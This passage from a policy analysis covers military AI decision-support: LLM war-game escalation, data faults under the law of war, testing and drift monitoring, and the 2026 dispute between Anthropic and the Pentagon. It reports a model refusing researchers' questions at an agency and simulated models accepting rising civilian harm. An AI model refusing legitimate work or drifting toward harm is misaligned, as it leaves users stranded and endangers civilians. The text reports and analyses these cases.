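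The rise in expected deaths is the study's nearest, though indirect, measure of escalation. It shows that the models accepted more civilian harm as the crisis went on, but not that they widened the war or were more likely to start one. A single-question test would miss this kind of change. Drinkall cites research in which models that did well on single questions became inconsistent over longer exchanges, and small early errors spread.

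### What the simulations show about real staffs

The simulated countries had no staff to review a model's chosen action before the simulation carried it out, whereas a real adviser's plan has to get past officers, lawyers and politicians. The Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiment were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software. Real governments can also call each other, wait for a new photograph or ask an ally.

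The game itself may encourage force. Drinkall mentions Emery's hypothesis that abstract computer-assisted war games tend to escalate further, even to nuclear use, because the players don't feel the human consequences. If so, people might also escalate in Drinkall's game, and the models' results would partly reflect its design. Having officers play the same scenario with the same options would help to separate the effect of the game from that of the models.

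The three models are also old now. Drinkall tested the public versions and doesn't claim that his results predict how models adapted for military use would behave.

In his comparison of models given the same instructions, Llama selected almost four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini. A defence ministry that replaces one model with another because of price or a contract dispute may therefore unintentionally change the kind of plans its officers see.

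The simulations also leave out most of what makes the action-reaction cycle dangerous. All the countries received a summary of recent moves, while real staffs receive late and contradictory reports. A better test would give one country a false report, such as the one labelling lorries as launchers, without telling the other. Researchers could run the same crisis with and without the error and measure how often the countries recovered. They could also use different models for the two sides, since real rivals are unlikely to rely on the same one.

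### When better information slows a crisis

Information can also calm a crisis, as it may have done in 1983. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war. His report was better evidence than hundreds of sightings of full car parks, because he was in a position to know what NATO intended.

Learning that the other side is afraid can also help. A week after the exercise, President Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended one. The following June, he read a CIA memorandum on Soviet preparations for war and called the events "really scary".

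AI could provide some of this help. It could compare an exercise with those of earlier years and show that most of its features were routine. It could also check a government's own plans for moves a rival might misread. The advisory board faulted American intelligence because its assessments never led the United States to reconsider its own actions in this way.

Faster software can also give leaders more time to think. If they have 25 minutes and software cuts the time spent sorting satellite and radar data from 12 minutes to two, they have 23 minutes left instead of 13. But they lose this benefit if a rival's faster weapons shorten the warning, or if officers feel they must respond as soon as the software has finished.

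The board's main recommendation was that intelligence agencies set out each plausible explanation, with its probability and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 they had instead told the president that Soviet leaders didn't see a real danger of imminent conflict. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that the Soviet warnings were propaganda and a 20 per cent chance that the fear was real, and that dismissing real fear would do 100 units of harm while taking propaganda seriously would do 5. Dismissing the warnings would then have an expected harm of 20, and taking them seriously only 4. A president who heard only the more likely explanation would dismiss the warnings, despite the greater expected harm.

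Taking a rival's fear seriously helps only if it leads to reassurance or restraint. If it leads a government to raise its own alert, it can feed the cycle. Perroots knew that Soviet aircraft were on alert but not how frightened Soviet leaders might be. Better sensors would have shown him more aircraft on alert, which might have made him more inclined to respond in kind. To judge the alert correctly, he needed to know the reason for it. Satellite images can't show that, and a government may learn it only from a well-placed source or by asking its rival.

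## When reliance on such a system is justified

Most military software is useful for some tasks and misleading for others, so an army can't decide once and for all whether to trust a system. Reliance is justified when tests have shown that the system works for the specific task, setting and data involved, and when someone can detect if that stops being true.

A model that reliably finds lorries may be useless for telling whose they are. A system that passes every test can still fail a month later if, for example, shelling closes the roads by day and all traffic moves at night.

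People can rely on a system without understanding how it works, as officers do with weather forecasts. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024) that forecasters have plentiful measurements and well-understood physical laws, yet can predict reliably only a week or so ahead. For uprisings, there are at most a few hundred past examples, and nobody can measure people's intentions directly. Software that predicts uprisings therefore needs much more proof than weather forecasting does, and that proof is much harder to get.

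### What the law of war asks of an attacker

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, sets three main duties for people who plan or order attacks. Distinction means attacking only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to break either of the other rules. Each data fault can interfere with each duty:

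| | Incomplete data | Biased data | Context-insensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distinction** | A barracks has become a clinic | Training labels count police as fighters | Wedding guests firing into the air look like attackers |
| **Proportionality** | The estimate omits a family that moved in last week | Phone counts miss children | Peacetime patterns put people at work when they are sheltering at home |
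| **Precautions** | The record shows no date, so nobody looks for a newer image | Checkers use the same faulty definition as the model | Planners pick an hour that is quiet in one city and busy in another |

Distinction is harder when a target is military only because of its use, like a house that serves as a command post, than when it is military by nature, like an ammunition depot. The use of a house can change overnight, and a model has to infer it from what people do there. Experts at a SIPRI workshop warned that such a model might mistake local religious practices for enemy activity. They also discussed a hypothetical drone that holds fire when it detects arms raised above the head. The drone might attack people in places where surrender is signalled with other gestures.

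Proportionality sets no fixed ratio between civilian deaths and military advantage, so software can't calculate whether an attack is proportionate, but it can estimate how many civilians are at risk. If it reports 2 civilians in a building when there are 20, a commander may weigh the attack conscientiously and still approve one he would have refused had he known the true number. Whether he has broken the law depends largely on whether he should have foreseen the error.

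Careless reliance on software is most likely to breach the duty of precautions. In SIPRI's reading, negligence can be enough to breach it, so a commander who acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it can break the law without meaning to harm a civilian. The duty may also extend to developers' choices, such as training a model only on Western news reports. In their SIPRI report, Bruun and Bo argue that reducing bias may be a legal obligation, not just good practice.

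### Whether it matters which tool supplied the information

In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC accepts that software can help commanders obey the law, which requires them to assess information from all available sources. But it considers a single system's output unlikely to be enough for a legal assessment. It also wants staff to keep enough time to deliberate, and cites US Army guidance on "tactical patience", which means slowing down to reduce civilian casualties.

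Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that these systems have escaped scrutiny because they seem only to assist people. They cite reports of Israel's campaign in Gaza to argue that the software increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets, which can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, until states meet several conditions, including meaningful human control and reliable, explainable systems.

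Human Rights Watch also considers how much haste the law allows. The law requires only feasible precautions, meaning those practicable in the circumstances, and a crew with thirty seconds before a missile lands can check less than a planner with a week. But an army that chooses a faster method of attack can't use the resulting time pressure to excuse skipping checks. On this reading, a launcher about to fire may justify a quick decision, but a plan to strike 1,000 targets on the first day does not.

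The opposing view is that the legal test is whether a commander used the available information reasonably at the time, whatever tool supplied it. Commanders have always relied on informants, maps and pilots' reports, all of which can be wrong, and it would be strange to forbid a more accurate source just because a computer produced it. SIPRI also cites experts who stress that the law gives armies broad discretion in defining targets.

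A standard of reasonableness is persuasive, but a commander can reasonably rely on a source only if he has some idea how reliable it is. An intelligence officer may know that an informant has been right four times out of five. The equivalent for a model is a test record from similar conditions, and without one it is hard to see what would make reliance reasonable. The standard therefore requires most of the safeguards that critics want.

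The two sides still disagree about what armies should do before they have such evidence. Human Rights Watch would make them wait, while the other side would leave the decision to each commander. Leaving it to commanders is risky because their habits help determine what counts as reasonable. If most armies rely on untested software, a commander who does the same will look no worse than his peers, and protection for civilians will weaken without any change in the law. A moratorium, however, may delay software that would have saved people.

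### Before the system goes into use

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to check whether any new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, explain that it is unclear which AI systems this covers and when an updated system becomes "new". A model updated every week would need 52 reviews a year if each update counted, but if none did, the review of the first version may reveal little about the fiftieth.

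Goussac and Boulanin see procurement as the point when a state can turn general principles into requirements. Buyers should ask whether they need AI for the task at all, test the supplier's claims independently, and settle who is responsible for which decisions. States should also publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and confidence thresholds. A tester can check whether a system meets a contract that allows at most 2 wrong sites in every 100 flagged, in a named province and on images less than two days old, but not one that only requires "high accuracy".

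A written scope states what the system is for, where staff may use it and with what data. Probasco and colleagues describe a narrow tool that works out which ground an observer, such as a sniper, can see from a given point. They contrast it with chatbots that suppliers present as something like an all-purpose "battle buddy", which nobody could test for every task an officer might give it. A scope guards against context-insensitivity because staff can't use a desert model in a forest without a new decision. However, a system used within its scope can still rely on an outdated record of a building.

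Staff should also record where each fact came from, its date and when someone last checked it. These records help staff spot outdated data and see when two apparently separate reports come from the same intercepted call. They don't reveal facts that nobody collected, and they can be complete even when a policeman has been wrongly labelled a fighter. Buyers need the supplier's cooperation to get such records for training data. Some government officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many states would insist on that access.

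Testing on local and recent cases catches context-insensitivity. It can also catch bias, but only if the testers label the cases from separate evidence. Such a test needs many cases, because software that is wrong 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 100 test cases right. A perfect score on 100 cases is therefore good evidence only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes a perfect score on about 300, and an army may not have that many confirmed local examples at the start of a war. Even a large test can miss rare events, such as a surrender, and it can't cover later changes.

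In November 2025, Britain's defence ministry began piloting the AI Model Arena, which evaluates models against the ministry's own benchmarks. Buyers can use the results to check suppliers' claims, but a model that does well on a general benchmark still needs testing where the army will use it.

### While the system is in use

Designers can let a system abstain, or give no recommendation, when an image is unlike its training data or the evidence conflicts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations would be wrong, and the system abstains on 200 cases that include 30 of those errors. The other 800 contain 20 errors, so the error rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, but staff must assess the 200 cases themselves. Abstaining helps most with unfamiliar images. It doesn't help with biased labels or an old record, because the model has no unusual input to detect.

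The wording of an answer can also help officers judge whether to rely on it. Probasco and colleagues prefer a message saying that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with certain signs to one that gives "a 90% chance of an uprising". The first wording gives an officer reason to ask where and when those cases happened.

Checking against an independent second source catches the widest range of errors. A drone, a patrol or a telephone call can reveal an outdated record, a family the system missed or a misread signal. The check fails when the two sources share an origin or a definition. For example, if the model wrongly counts policemen as fighters, an informant who does the same will confirm the mistake.

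Someone also has to watch for drift, a gradual or sudden change that makes the system less accurate than it was in testing. Suppose the software is normally wrong 5 per cent of the time, and staff check 20 random recommendations a day and raise an alarm if 4 or more are wrong. They will get a false alarm about once every two months. If the error rate jumps to 20 per cent, they have a 59 per cent chance of noticing on the first day and an 83 per cent chance of noticing by the second.

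Comparing new images with the training images takes less work, because nobody has to verify answers, but it misses changes in what a signal means. Neither method is much use against a bias present from the start, because the checkers may share it or have come to regard it as normal.

Finally, commanders need to be able to stop using the system. Probasco and colleagues want every deployment to be reversible, with commanders adjusting or ending it as conditions change, much as they already tighten and relax rules of engagement. Stopping limits the damage from a fault only after somebody has found it. Commanders also need a fallback, because they will be reluctant to switch the software off if nobody on the staff remembers how to build a target list without it.

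These safeguards depend on trained people. CSET recommends examinations for operators of systems involved in lethal decisions, regular certification of units, and an officer in each unit to document errors. Operators also need to see the test results, because the West Point cadets relied more on advice that was merely described as well tested. Probasco and colleagues propose publishing some incident reports, partly to make a rival less likely to mistake a software failure for aggression. A suspicious rival might not believe the reports, but they would still offer it an explanation other than an attack.

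### One recommendation, checked step by step

In a hypothetical case, a system identifies a warehouse in a river port as an ammunition store and recommends striking it. Its score of 0.93 is above the commander's threshold of 0.9. It lists three grounds: lorries arrive at night, an intercepted call mentions a delivery, and an intelligence summary names the building.

The written scope covers storage sites anywhere in the province, so it does not rule this one out. The data records show that the satellite images are from last night, but that nobody has confirmed in the past 14 months who uses the building. They also show that the intelligence summary relied on the intercepted call, so there are two independent grounds instead of three.

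In local tests, the system was right about 54 of 60 sites, but only 4 of the 60 were in the port, and it was wrong about 2 of those. Four sites are too few to show how accurate it is in the port, so the tests give no real support for trusting the score here. The system doesn't abstain, because lorries at a warehouse resemble its training data.

An officer asks for a second source. The army's liaison with aid agencies reports that one of them rented half the warehouse last month, and that evening drone footage shows workers unloading sacks of flour. Nobody knows what is in the other half. If it holds ammunition, the warehouse may still be a lawful target, but the commander has to weigh the harm to the aid workers and the food against the military gain. He could also wait until the workers have gone home, or attack the ammunition after it is moved. The score of 0.93 doesn't help him find out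 what is in the other half, weigh the harm or decide when to attack.

The daily checks suggest that the score was so high because the system counted night traffic as evidence. Two weeks ago, shelling closed the port's roads during the day, so all lorries there now travel at night, and the system's errors in the port have risen. The commander bars the use of night traffic as evidence in the port and leaves the system running elsewhere. Staff then recheck 11 other port targets for which the system used the same evidence. They can find these targets only because the system recorded its grounds for each one.

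The system was still useful because it drew attention to a building nobody had been watching. Relying on software to suggest where to look needs far less proof than relying on it to decide what to strike, as long as someone has time to look.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The most advanced international talks concern autonomous weapons and leave out most decision support. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states extended the talks for two years in November 2026, and that any of the 128 member states of the weapons convention under which they are held can block an agreement. About 100 countries had backed regulation of weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Stop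 Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records much wider support in the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, but the resolution doesn't bind the states building the weapons.

Decision support gets more attention in less formal settings. The General Assembly arranged exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for them. *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* (Arguello, 2026) builds on remarks made there and proposes five questions governments should ask before signing a military AI contract.

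The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also cover more than autonomous weapons. The first two were held in The Hague and Seoul, and the third in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The third summit focused on turning principles into practice, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026). The summits have produced political commitments that are not legally binding.

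The main US policy on human judgement in weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", realistic testing, and approval by senior officials. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* points out that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks plans. An autonomous drone may therefore face a stricter review than a program that proposes a thousand targets for people to approve. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and traceability, apply more widely but are much less specific.

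Goussac and Boulanin found that public documents don't explain how thorough legal, safety and ethical reviews will fit into the faster timetable that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026. They also list a shortage of skilled workers among the problems armed forces face when buying AI. The shortage matters because testing takes many hours of skilled work. If confirming one test case takes an hour, the 300 cases in the earlier example take 300 hours, and each new province or major update may need its own set of cases.

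### Limits set by a supplier

A supplier can also restrict how an army uses its product. In February 2026 Anthropic refused Hegseth's request to drop limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a California judge rejected one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the procurement law behind it did not require hostile intent. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, which the government opposed. The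 court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts.

The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The appeals court found this concern reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). To a unit, such a refusal is like an abstention, and either can leave people stranded if they didn't expect it. One argument for supplier limits is that a developer may know more than its customer about where a model is unreliable. An army can also plan around a limit written into the contract.

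These limits restrict how an army uses a model but do not address the quality of the model's data. For example, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have corrected the outdated record behind the Minab strike.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting for proof can also lead to deaths. Probasco and colleagues recall General Colin Powell's rule of thumb that a commander needs at least 40 per cent of the relevant information to decide, but that a decision made with more than 70 per cent is likely to come too late. An army faces a similar problem when it decides whether to adopt a tool.

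Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a month, and its staff choose the wrong building in 4 of them. New software would cut this to 2 if it works in the current theatre, but raise it to 10 if it doesn't. A proper local test takes three months. If the software works, waiting for the test causes 6 extra wrong strikes. If it doesn't work, using it during those three months causes 18 extra. On these numbers, skipping the test makes sense only if the chance that the software works is above 75 per cent. Before a local test, the army has little basis for estimating that chance.

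The army can reduce the drawbacks of waiting by running the software alongside the staff during the test, without letting it influence them, and comparing the judgements of both with what later turns out to be true. This takes extra work but exposes nobody to untested recommendations. It also provides the kind of comparison between software and people that is missing for Lavender.

An army that refuses a good tool loses the labour the tool would have saved. Even a tenth of the saving that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit to Maven would free almost 200 people. They could check targets against new images and local sources if the army kept them for that work.

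Early use is easiest to justify when the software can only hold a strike back, as with Palantir's tools for re-examining targets. If such a tool holds back a strike by mistake, staff can check the target again and release the strike, although a real launcher may fire in the meantime. An army can therefore accept weaker evidence that the tool works than it would need for software that adds targets.
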